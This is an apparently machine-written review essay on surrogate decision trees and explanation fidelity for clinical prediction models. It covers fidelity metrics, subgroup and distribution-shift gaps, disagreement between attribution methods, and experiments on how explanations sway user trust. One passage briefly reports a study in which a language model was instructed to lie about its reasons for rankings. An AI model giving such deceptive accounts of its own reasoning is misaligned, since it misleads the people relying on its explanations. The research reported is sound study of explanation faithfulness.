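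Wu and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for being hard to imitate with a decision tree. They compared these with networks trained under two standard penalties that keep the weights small, at points where the imitating trees were about equally long. When a tree needed two to ten questions on average to classify a sepsis patient, the networks trained with the tree penalty had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher. For predicting a dangerously low count of immune cells in HIV patients, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 with trees of 10 to 15 questions. For predicting who would have trouble taking their drugs, it was 0.03 to 0.05 with trees of 19 to 25 questions, and no method did well with shorter trees.

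These AUCs are for the networks, so a hospital that used only the tree couldn't assume it would match them. Wu and colleagues reported fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. It ranged from 0.81 for in-hospital death among sepsis patients to 0.93 for several other outcomes. Repeated training runs on the sepsis data produced trees of nearly the same shape and size.

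A specialist in sepsis treatment looked at two of the trees and said they helped him understand what the networks might be doing and decide whether to trust them. The tree for ventilation made sense to him because it used breathing rate, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tree for deaths in hospital did not, because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some young patients with it. This led to hypotheses about missing variables that might have affected the training.

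The puzzling tree also had the lowest fidelity: its predictions differed from its network's on 19% of test examples. The strange predictions may have come from the network, or the tree may have introduced them. To find out, someone has to run the network on those patients, much as Bastani and colleagues checked their forest.

### Later studies

Gao, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning models for hospital readmission prediction*, applied Bastani and colleagues' method to the records of 58,036 patients at a teaching hospital in Southeast Asia. They wanted to predict who would return to hospital within 30 or 90 days. Their main change was to train the tree on the black box's risk scores instead of its yes-or-no predictions, which greatly improved the tree's accuracy. The single tree predicted about as well as the best black box.

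Single trees did better here than in Che and colleagues' study, but readmission may be an easier case for a surrogate. The data were administrative, with facts such as length of stay and type of admission but few clinical details, and Gao and colleagues note that models built on such data typically reach an AUC of only 0.6 to 0.7. With so little information, a complicated model may be only slightly more accurate than a simple one, so a surrogate would have little accuracy to lose. They also found that the tree's main risk factors agreed with those in the medical literature. This makes the tree plausible, but it is weak evidence that the tree was faithful to the black box, because a tree trained directly on readmissions might well have found the same factors.

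*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* reports a harder test, on data from four past drug trials in a form of heart failure. The black boxes estimated how much each patient would benefit from the drug, and the surrogates were decision trees with at most three questions per patient. The trees' results matched those of the black boxes in 78% to 82% of cases, depending on the trial. The paper describes the trees' rules as "bedside-applicable", which seems optimistic given that the results differed for roughly one patient in five.

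In the newest work, researchers have mostly stopped using small trees. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, distilled six large pretrained networks on 19 health datasets of 299 to 9,105 patients each. These networks aren't retrained for each task. They predict a new patient's outcome by comparing that patient's record with those of patients whose outcomes are known. Their predictions are overconfident for patients whose outcomes they have already been given. To avoid this, Tanna and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and collected predictions for each group from a network that had been given only the other four.

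On the datasets with two possible outcomes, the networks had average AUCs of 0.864 to 0.875, and their boosted-tree surrogates had average AUCs of 0.860 to 0.865. The surrogates' risk estimates were also closer to the observed rates than those of similar trees trained directly on outcomes. But plain logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.857 and estimated risks about as well as the surrogates. On datasets like these, a hospital could get nearly all the accuracy of the networks from logistic regression, which statisticians have long been able to interpret.

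Tanna and colleagues built their surrogates for speed. The surrogates made predictions in about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the fastest of the original networks took 187 milliseconds on a specialised one. A surrogate could have up to 300 trees, each up to six questions deep, so nobody could read it as an explanation. Distillation also failed badly on a kidney disease dataset with three possible outcomes, where the AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.749. Tanna and colleagues attribute this drop to how they set up the trees for more than two classes.

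In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a study in Pavia, Italy, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians past COVID-19 cases from their own hospital's emergency department. A gradient-boosted model had predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. One of the explanations was a path through a local surrogate tree, which agreed with the model in 48 of the 50 cases.

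The clinicians agreed with the predictions 86% of the time on average, although half of the predictions each of them saw were wrong. This can't be attributed to the surrogate alone, because they also saw a SHAP list and the prediction and explanation of a second, readable model. Bergomi and colleagues showed the correct predictions first so that early mistakes wouldn't turn the clinicians against the system, which may have made them too trusting when the wrong ones followed. The clinicians' answers also didn't affect any patient's care.

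### Has any hospital used one?

There seems to be no published report of a hospital using a tree surrogate of a black-box model in live care. A hospital or software company may have done so without publishing it, but reviews of the field suggest that surrogates are rare and that few have got past the prototype stage.

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 305 studies, of which only five used surrogates or similar simplified models. Most of these were concepts or early demonstrations, which the review attributes to concerns about fidelity and reproducibility. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* covers 16 papers on what healthcare professionals think of such systems. A few of the systems were in use or nearly ready for use, but most were prototypes or awaiting introduction. Their explanations were mainly lists of important features.

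Che and colleagues applied their surrogate to stored intensive care records, but descriptions of this research can suggest that it was used in patient care. Moss and colleagues, for example, include it in a table of readable methods "applied" to intensive care data. According to the abstract of *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* (2017), which describes the same method, the method can provide interpretable models to clinicians, but this does not show whether any clinician has treated a child differently because of one.

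Hospitals already run boosted trees. According to *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center runs a gradient-boosted model every week inside its electronic records to estimate patients' risk of death and major heart problems within 30 days. The review doesn't describe it as a surrogate. The eCARTv5 warning system also uses boosted trees. Hospitals can evidently use this technology, so the lack of surrogates probably has more to do with low demand than with technical limits. If boosted trees trained on outcomes are nearly as accurate as a deep network, a hospital has little reason to train the network first and then train trees to imitate it.

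Evidence about effects on care is scarce for other kinds of explanation too. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI for scans done at the bedside or in the clinic. Two showed users explanations, as heatmaps or boxes drawn on the image, and none of the 20 tested whether explanations changed a clinical decision.

The evidence for surrogates is strongest where developers use them to audit a model, though this evidence comes from a few cases. An imperfect surrogate tree can still work for an audit, because a developer who sees something odd can check it against the black box and the data. There is reasonable evidence that boosted surrogates can match a neural network's AUC, but it comes from stored and mostly small datasets, and the surrogates that did so were usually too large to read. Nobody has yet shown that a surrogate changes what clinicians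 do for their patients, let alone improves their care.

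## What does a fidelity score show, and what does it hide?

The simplest fidelity score is the share of patients for whom the surrogate and the black box give the same yes-or-no answer. If they agree on 970 of 1,000 patients, fidelity is 97%. The calculation doesn't use the patients' outcomes, so a hospital can do it before knowing who deteriorated. For the same reason, the score can't show whether either model is right.

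### One pair of models, several scores

Suppose a ward's network and its surrogate tree each decide which of 1,000 patients need a warning. The network flags 60 patients and the tree flags 40, with 35 in common.

| | Tree flags | Tree doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flags | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Network doesn't flag | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The models agree on 970 of 1,000 patients (35 flagged by both and 935 by neither), so fidelity is 97%. But the tree reproduces only 35 of the network's 60 warnings, or 58%. For the other 25, the tree puts the patient at low risk, so it can't explain the warning. Most of the agreement comes from patients whom neither model flags. A tree that never flagged anyone would score 94%, and one that flagged 40 patients at random would score about 90%.

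The F1 score, which Bastani and colleagues used for their diabetes forest, avoids this problem by leaving out the patients whom neither model flags. It is twice the number of patients both models flag, divided by the number the network flags plus the number the tree flags. Here that is 70/100, or 0.70, and a tree that flags no one scores 0.

Wu and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.81 for deaths among sepsis patients, which is hard to judge because it measures plain agreement between the tree and the network. If the network predicted death in fewer than 19% of the test examples, a tree that never predicted death would have scored higher.

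Neither agreement nor F1 measures how far apart the two risk estimates are. With a warning threshold of 50%, estimates of 49% and 51% count as a disagreement, while 51% and 95% count as a match. Squared error uses the estimates themselves, averaging the squared difference between the surrogate's risk and the black box's risk over all patients. For the six invented patients whose risks two small trees imitated, the squared errors added up to 192. The average is 32, and its square root, 5.7 percentage points, is the size of a typical mismatch.

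Researchers often convert squared error into R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the black box's outputs. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than giving every patient the average risk. The six-patient surrogate had an R² of 0.96, yet one of its three warnings was for a patient the black box didn't flag.

A developer can usually raise any of these scores by making the surrogate larger. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off between fidelity and complexity, and mentions trees with hundreds of levels that imitate image-recognition networks. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the developer also reports the size of the tree.

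### A close copy can still be wrong

Fidelity limits how far the tree's accuracy can be from the network's, but doesn't determine the tree's accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of patients for whom a yes-or-no prediction was right. When two such predictions disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the network is right about 900 patients in 1,000 and the tree disagrees with it about 30, the tree could be right about as few as 870 patients, if the network was right about all 30, or as many as 930, if the network was wrong about all 30.

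If the network's accuracy is a and the fidelity is f, the tree's accuracy lies between a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|. For a network with accuracy 0.90, that range is 0.87 to 0.93 when fidelity is 0.97, and 0.71 to 0.91 when fidelity is 0.81.

The more accurate model may still be worse for patients. Suppose 4 of the 25 patients flagged only by the network went on to deteriorate. The tree was right not to flag the other 21, so leaving out all 25 warnings makes it more accurate overall, but the four patients who deteriorated got no warning from it.

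A similar rule applies to numerical predictions such as length of stay. If the network's typical error is two days and the typical mismatch between the tree and the network is one day, the tree's typical error is between one and three days. (Typical here means the square root of the average squared error.)

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example of a surrogate that matched a neural network closely but predicted the real costs badly. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network's predictions had an R² of 0.87 against the real costs. A plain weighted sum of the inputs, trained directly on the costs, had an R² of 0.78. Eshbaugh then trained another weighted sum to imitate the network. Its R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs, so anyone who wanted a simple model of costs would have done better to train it on the costs directly.

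The surrogate in that experiment wasn't a tree, and Eshbaugh reports one result per model without the variation between training runs. The experiment shows that a high-fidelity surrogate can lose more accuracy than the network had gained, but not how often this happens.

### Who gets the poor match?

An average can hide a poor match for a minority of patients. In the 1,000-patient example, the tree agrees with the network on about 99.5% of the patients the network doesn't flag but only about 58% of those it does, and doctors mostly need explanations for the flagged patients.

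In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity on data that included records from 21,139 intensive care patients. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network to predict death, treated both as black boxes, and fitted small decision trees to imitate them. The neural network predicted survival for 92% of patients, so a tree that always predicted survival would have agreed with it 92% of the time.

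They also measured fidelity with an AUC, which here is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random patient the black box predicted would die as higher risk than a random patient it predicted would survive. The tree's AUC was 0.85 when imitating the logistic regression but only 0.73 when imitating the neural network.

They then compared fidelity for male and female patients. Besides trees, they tested LIME and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. The table gives the differences between the sexes in percentage points.

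| Black box | Surrogate | Gap in agreement | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Tree | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Logistic regression | Additive model | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Neural network | Tree | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Neural network | Additive model | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Neural network | LIME | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The tree that imitated the logistic regression looks almost equally faithful for both sexes when fidelity is measured by agreement, but there is a gap of 8.1 points when it is measured by AUC. The gap in the regression's own AUC for predicting deaths was 3.6 points. However, the test set had only about 2,100 patients, and the regression predicted death for roughly 85 of them (about 4%), so chance could account for a good part of the 8.1 points.

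Some gaps outside medicine were much larger. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted people's incomes, its agreement with the network differed by 20.6 points between men and women. In data on law students, agreement was 21.4 points below average for the racial group where it was lowest.

Leaving sex out of the data doesn't prevent these gaps. None of the models used the patients' sex, but Balagopalan and colleagues could predict it fairly well from the other measurements. Models may be harder to imitate for small groups, though the group with the worst fidelity wasn't always the smallest. Training the trees on equal numbers from each group didn't reliably help, and it considerably widened the gap for the tree that imitated the logistic regression. Retraining the neural network to treat the sexes more equally reduced the tree's gap in agreement from 2.0 to 1.6 points, but its gap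 in AUC rose from 3.0 to 4.1 points.

A fidelity gap can mislead someone who uses the surrogate to check the black box for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the difference between two groups' average predictions in the surrogate equals the same difference in the black box plus the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Error here means the surrogate's prediction minus the black box's. Suppose the black box gives men an average risk of 12% and women 10%. If the surrogate's estimates match the black box's on average for men but are 2 percentage points too high for women, the surrogate will show no difference between the sexes, and an auditor who reads only the surrogate will miss the difference in the black box.

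It is less certain that such gaps lead to worse decisions. In Balagopalan and colleagues' simulation of law school admissions, larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the quality of decisions about men and women. But they had to assume how strongly explanations sway an admissions officer, using figures from experiments on a different task.

### When the patients change

A fidelity score applies to the patients used to measure it. Suppose a black box warns about everyone who breathes more than 24 times a minute, while the surrogate warns about everyone on extra oxygen. If the same 60 patients in 1,000 meet both conditions and no one else meets either, fidelity is 100%. Then the hospital starts giving oxygen routinely after certain operations, which puts 100 patients with normal breathing on oxygen. The surrogate now flags 160 patients, and the black box still flags 60. Agreement falls to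 90% and F1 to 0.55, although neither model has changed.

In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) measured this kind of loss on the records of about 22,000 patients from two California counties. The black box was a neural network that predicted whether a patient had a diabetes diagnosis. They built explanations on data from one county and tested them on data from the other. Agreement with the network fell from 0.79 to 0.61 for a set of if-then rules made by an older method, from 0.81 to 0.69 for a collection of LIME models, and from 0.83 to 0.68 for a collection of SHAP models.

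Their own method trains the surrogate to match the black box even when patients' data are changed slightly in the way that most reduces agreement. With a separate rule set for each cluster of similar patients, agreement fell only from 0.84 in the first county to 0.78 in the second. With a single rule set, it fell from 0.73 to 0.69, which was lower than the older rules' agreement in the first county but higher in the second. A hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere would probably prefer the more robust rules, but should measure fidelity again on its own patients whichever rules it uses.

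Fidelity can also stay the same while the models' accuracy changes. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices without data from the areas with the lowest or highest incomes. In the low-income areas, the R² between the surrogate and the network dropped from about 0.65 to 0.29. In the high-income areas, it stayed at about 0.65, but the network's predictions were so much worse that the surrogate became more accurate than the network.

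### Same answers, different reasons

The oxygen example is invented, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 real datasets. Models with equivalent predictions could still have different attribution explanations, mainly because they were of different types. A surrogate is nearly always a different type of model from its black box, so this result is a reason to doubt that a tree with high fidelity relies on the same measurements as the network.

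Similar evidence comes from intensive care, though it isn't about surrogates. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* reports that Stenwig and colleagues found that SHAP rankings from several models predicting deaths in intensive care often differed from one another and from medical knowledge.

One way to check whether two models make the same prediction for different reasons is to change a single input and see whether both respond in the same way. Bastani and colleagues did something like this with their diabetes forest, asking, for example, whether the predicted risk would fall if a smoker of a certain age stopped smoking. The tree matched the forest on all four questions they checked, and a list of if-then rules matched it on three. Four questions are too few to establish much, but this test comes closer to what a doctor wants to know than a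 fidelity score does.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proved that their stricter kind of fidelity gives some protection here. Suppose each patient's data are changed slightly, in whatever way most widens the gap between the two models, and the surrogate's risk estimates are still within 3 points of the black box's on average. Then the effect of a small change in any one measurement differs between the models by at most 6 points on average. Ordinary fidelity doesn't guarantee this, because it compares the models only on patients' unaltered data.

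### Why explanations of one prediction disagree

Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction by the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies, and 21 had run into this. The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on a neural network trained on criminal justice data with only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated in some cases, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement tended to be greater with more features, which is a concern for hospital records with hundreds.

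One cause is that the methods test different changes to the patient's data. Suppose a black box puts the risk at 10% for anyone who breathes up to 24 times a minute and at 60% for anyone who breathes faster. For a patient who takes 30 breaths a minute, a method that tries 29 and 31 finds no change in risk and gives breathing rate a score of zero. Another method replaces her rate with a typical 16, which lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, and ranks breathing rate first. Both results describe the model correctly, but for different changes in her breathing rate.

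Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a weighted sum to the black box around the patient. The methods differ only in which altered versions of the patient they use and how they measure the mismatch. The paper also proves that no explanation can be best for every set of altered versions. If a simple explanation matches a more complex black box well on one set, then on some other set its largest error is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error any such simple model could achieve across all patients. Which explanation is best therefore depends on which changes to the patient matter.

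Methods also divide credit differently when two features work together. Suppose the predicted risk is 60% if a patient both breathes fast and is on extra oxygen, and 10% otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the risk by 50 points, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives each a score of 50. SHAP splits the 50 points between them, giving each 25.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to this division of credit and to how a method "removes" a feature, which in practice means replacing its value. If the method replaces a patient's fast breathing rate with that of a random person on the ward, the new rate will probably be normal and the predicted risk will drop. If it uses the rate of another patient on extra oxygen, the new rate will probably be fast too, and breathing will appear to matter less.

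Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a comparison is informative only if the methods use the same settings, such as the same replacement values, because otherwise they calculate different quantities. A method that gives a different ranking each time it runs with identical settings is more worrying. Surrogate trees can also change between runs, as Bastani and colleagues found with their diabetes forest.

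Few users can resolve disagreements between explanations themselves. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, data scientists and academic researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### What intensive care staff thought of the disagreement

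Clinicians seem less troubled by it. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (*JMIR Human Factors*, 2026), Jessica Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw a prototype tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early warning score. It showed two real patients for whom the prediction had been correct and, for each, listed the three main factors behind the prediction according to two explanation methods.

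For one patient, Method 1's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while none of Method 2's factors matched it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The participants mostly didn't mind these differences as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 indicated that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to work out what was wrong with the patient. Three participants pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision.

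This attitude makes sense if every alert leads to a bedside examination, because the doctor will then find out what is wrong without the model's help. The reasons for an alert matter more to a doctor who wants to override it, for instance because extra paperwork seems to have raised the score.

The interviews can't show how clinicians would handle that situation, because both alerts were correct. The participants were also discussing a prototype, and the researchers had found them through clinical collaborators and their contacts. Rahman and colleagues call for research on cases where the tool's prediction conflicts with the clinician's reasoning.

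Another problem is that the study treated an explanation as better if it named the vital sign that later set off the alarm. Naming that sign makes an explanation plausible to a clinician, but the model made its prediction up to eight hours earlier and may have relied on something else. Method 2, whose factors looked wrong for the first patient, may have been the more faithful of the two. One senior doctor preferred the method that fitted what he called "my ground truth", meaning his own view of the patient rather than how the model worked.

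## Do clinicians accept or override advice according to how faithful the explanation is?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this with a tree surrogate. The closest experiments used highlighted words, heat maps or written reasons, and most of the participants weren't clinicians. The results suggest that people respond to how sensible an explanation looks, and that low fidelity deters them only when it makes the explanation look odd.

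### What a direct test would need

A direct test would have doctors or nurses accept or override advice about particular patients. They would all get the same advice, but would be randomly assigned to see either a faithful or an unfaithful explanation of it. If the accuracy of the advice also varied, it would be unclear whether clinicians were responding to the accuracy or to the faithfulness of the explanation.

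The studies that used surrogate trees don't meet these conditions. Bastani and colleagues tested whether students could read a tree, but the students had no advice to accept or override. Bergomi and colleagues showed clinicians a surrogate tree, but it nearly always agreed with the model, so fidelity hardly varied. Other experiments with clinicians, such as *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, compared correct and incorrect advice but didn't vary fidelity.

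Low fidelity is not in itself a reason to override a warning. Suppose the tree beside a warning attributes the high score to extra paperwork. If the tree is faithful, the warning is probably false and the doctor can discount it. But if the tree is unfaithful, the score may have had nothing to do with paperwork, so she should ignore the tree and treat the warning like any other.

A doctor who took proper account of fidelity would therefore let faithful explanations influence her more than unfaithful ones, sometimes towards accepting the advice and sometimes towards overriding it. An experiment that only counted acceptances could miss this, because the two effects might cancel out. An experiment designed to detect it would need both sensible-looking and odd-looking explanations among the faithful ones and among the unfaithful ones.

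The test would also have to be fairly large. If clinicians accept about 65% of the advice, an experiment needs roughly 1,450 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. That would take about 73 clinicians if each judged 20 cases of each kind.

### Two wards with identical screens

Clinicians may be unable to respond to fidelity at all, because a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one can look identical. Suppose two wards use different black boxes, and both put patient F's risk at 72%. Clinicians on both wards see the same tree, which gives fast breathing and extra oxygen as the reasons. The first ward's model does rely on breathing and oxygen, but the second ward's model relies on how often nurses write notes, which happens to give the same score for this patient.

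The tree is faithful on the first ward but not on the second, yet the doctors see identical screens. Unless somebody tells them more about the models, the difference in fidelity can't affect how they respond to this warning.

A doctor knows that fast breathing can be dangerous, so she can judge whether the surrogate tree's explanation is a good reason to worry about the patient. She can't tell from her medical training whether the model's score depended on breathing rate. She would have to see how the model responds to other inputs, for instance whether the score falls when only the breathing rate changes.

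People who can run a model can check how faithful an explanation of it is, but a doctor on a ward round usually sees only the explanation. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which a language model built surrogates of 32 clinical models by querying them. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculation tool. The surrogates' predictions differed from the originals' by an average of 0.126 on the log-odds scale, or about 3 percentage points for a patient at 50% risk.

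Experiments can still find that fidelity affects people's decisions, but only through something the participants can see. What the unfaithful explanations looked like therefore matters a great deal.

### Highlighted words in tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied fidelity and accuracy separately. They recruited 327 members of the public online, of whom 286 gave usable answers. The participants imagined running a company's social media account and labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same tweets again with a system's labels in view.

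Each person saw one of three systems. The best, a neural network, labelled 97% of tweets correctly. A simpler model, which the researchers had deliberately made cruder, got 76% right. The worst was a copy of the neural network trained on reversed labels, so it got only 3% right. The system highlighted either the four words that most influenced its decision, about four random words, or nothing. This made nine groups of about 32 people.

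Papenmeier and colleagues checked the fidelity of the highlighting by giving each system only the highlighted words. With the faithful highlighting, the systems gave the same label as they did for the full tweet at least 97% of the time. With random words, they did so 72% to 77% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

The study measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire. It also measured how often participants switched to the system's label, as a share of the cases where their own label was correct and the system's was wrong.

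| System's accuracy | Highlighting | Stated trust | Switched to the system's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected stated trust more than fidelity did. No version of a less accurate system scored higher than any version of a more accurate one, and faithful highlighting did not raise trust in the system that was nearly always wrong. Fidelity made a clear difference only at 76% accuracy, where random highlighting lowered stated trust from 2.6 to 2.2 and faithful highlighting left it unchanged. At 97% accuracy, both kinds of highlighting lowered it. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a system to reason as they do,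 and are put off when the highlighted words don't match their own reasoning.

In the questionnaire, participants who used the best system without highlighting reported the most trust in it, yet they were the least likely to follow its mistakes. Those who saw faithful highlighting followed its mistakes six times as often. If this result is real, a faithful explanation made people more willing to accept bad advice.

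However, the best system usually mislabelled only one tweet in 15, so most participants had at most one chance to follow a mistake. In a group of 32, 36% is about a dozen people and 6% is two. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

The 76% system made three or four mistakes per set, which gave participants more chances to notice an error. Participants whose first label matched one of these mistakes switched to the correct label 19% of the time with random highlighting, 9% with faithful highlighting and 5% with none. Nonsensical explanations seem to have made people more suspicious, which helped when the system was wrong.

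A doctor may not notice that a surrogate tree is unfaithful, because it was trained on hospital records and will usually still mention breathing, oxygen and blood pressure. The unfaithful explanations in Papenmeier and colleagues' study were four random words from a tweet, which looked like nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether people would accept an unfaithful explanation that looked meaningful. Most people can also judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, but a ward doctor can't check in the same way whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow.

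### Unfaithful explanations that look reasonable

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues followed up this work with explanations that looked more alike. Thirty people from the researchers' social networks saw LIME or SHAP charts for a model that predicted school students' grades. The researchers edited the charts by hand so that they either agreed or substantially disagreed with a separate measure of which features mattered to the model.

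In a study by Wang and colleagues, the 30 participants trusted faithful and unfaithful charts about equally, according to both their questionnaire answers and their decisions. They made better decisions with either kind of chart than with none. The similar trust is what one would expect if people can't tell how faithful a chart is, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. Wang and colleagues also measured trust by the share of appropriate decisions, which isn't quite the same as how often people followed the model.

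In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed the ages of faces in photographs with a model's help. They rated how reasonable and understandable the explanations were, giving good ones 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71, so they noticed some difference. But the faulty explanations did not significantly reduce how closely their guesses followed the model's, even when the model was inaccurate. The estimate was fairly uncertain, and random explanations could have moved guesses up to a year and a half further from the model's.

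There is some evidence on the other side. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that users' stated trust fell when a language model was told to lie about its reasons for ranking items. The users could not see the model's actual reasoning, so the lies were presumably less convincing than the ordinary explanations. The researchers also only assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful.

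Two further experiments compared made-up explanations with no explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They then showed everyone suggestions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw a reason for each suggestion, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in the group that saw these reasons followed the suggestions, although that group reported more trust in the AI.

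That group had also done better before anyone saw the AI's suggestions, getting 70% of songs right against 63%, and had taken longer to answer, so its members may have had less reason to change their minds. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, got the opposite result for behaviour. Their 162 participants sorted items into two classes with help from a system that guessed at random. Those who saw a plausible made-up reason beside each guess more often changed their answers to match the system's than those who saw only the guess. They were also more confident in their final answers and trusted the system more.

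Sadeghi and colleagues chose tasks in which people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. They argue that people rely mostly on a system's performance when they can check its answers, and on other things, including explanations, when they can't. This might explain some of the disagreement between studies, since the Eurovision participants had useful intuitions. A warning about the next 24 hours is hard to check, so Sadeghi and colleagues' result is probably the more worrying one for a hospital.

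Neither experiment included a faithful explanation, so they can't show whether fidelity makes a difference. Sadeghi and colleagues did show that an explanation with no fidelity can increase reliance. Similarly, in *How do I fool you?* (2019), experts' trust in a black box depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, even though the black box used both.

### Doctors reading chest X-rays

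*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on AI explanations with medically trained people. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays online. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

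The suggestions came with no explanation for 20 of the images, a heat map for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for the remaining 20. The AI was right 70% of the time in each set. The participants were told they were using four different models, but the same network made all the suggestions.

Three experienced radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how correct it was about the X-ray. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a better-rated and a worse-rated half.

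Explanations helped when good ones came with correct advice and poor ones with incorrect advice. In those cases, participants who saw both a heat map and text were right 6.3 percentage points more often than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. In one case, the AI's suggested diagnosis of bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs was wrong, but the explanations were good enough to persuade participants to agree. In another, the suggested diagnosis of a partly collapsed lung was wrong, and poor explanations helped participants spot the error.

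When the advice was wrong, participants who had only a written explanation were right 7.3 percentage points less often than those who had both text and a heat map. Participants liked the text best and believed that the model with heat maps was less accurate, although the accuracy was the same. Some of the study's results lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of the combined explanations in matching cases remained significant.

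These participants clearly responded to the quality of explanations, but Kayser and colleagues didn't assign quality at random, because each explanation belonged to a particular image. A wrong suggestion may get a better-rated explanation when the X-ray contains something that looks like the disease, and that image would mislead people even without the explanation. The analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between images, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

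### Right about the patient, wrong about the model

Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists' ratings didn't measure fidelity. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow caused by pneumonia, and also a metal marker that the hospital uses only with its portable machine. Sicker patients are more likely to need the portable machine, so a model might learn to use the marker as a sign of pneumonia.

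| | Model relied on the shadow | Model relied on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation points to the shadow | Correct and faithful | Correct but unfaithful |
| Explanation points to the marker | Incorrect and unfaithful | Incorrect but faithful |

A radiologist would give high marks to any explanation that pointed to the shadow. If the model had relied on the marker, the radiologist would prefer an explanation that hid this serious fault to one that exposed it.

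Written explanations are especially likely to be correct but unfaithful. Kayser and colleagues' system learned to write them from radiologists' reports, and it wrote each one after the network had chosen a finding. It therefore learned to write what a radiologist might say about pneumonia, whether or not the network used the same evidence. The system's poor results when the advice was wrong fit this account, although the experiment didn't test it.

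Developers can make an explanation less faithful by trying to improve it for doctors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests insulin doses and lists reasons for them. A hospital in Shanghai has used it since December 2022. To produce the reasons, the program fits a weighted sum of patient features, including pairs of features, to the black box's outputs, and adds a penalty when the result breaks rules drawn from medical guidelines and experts.

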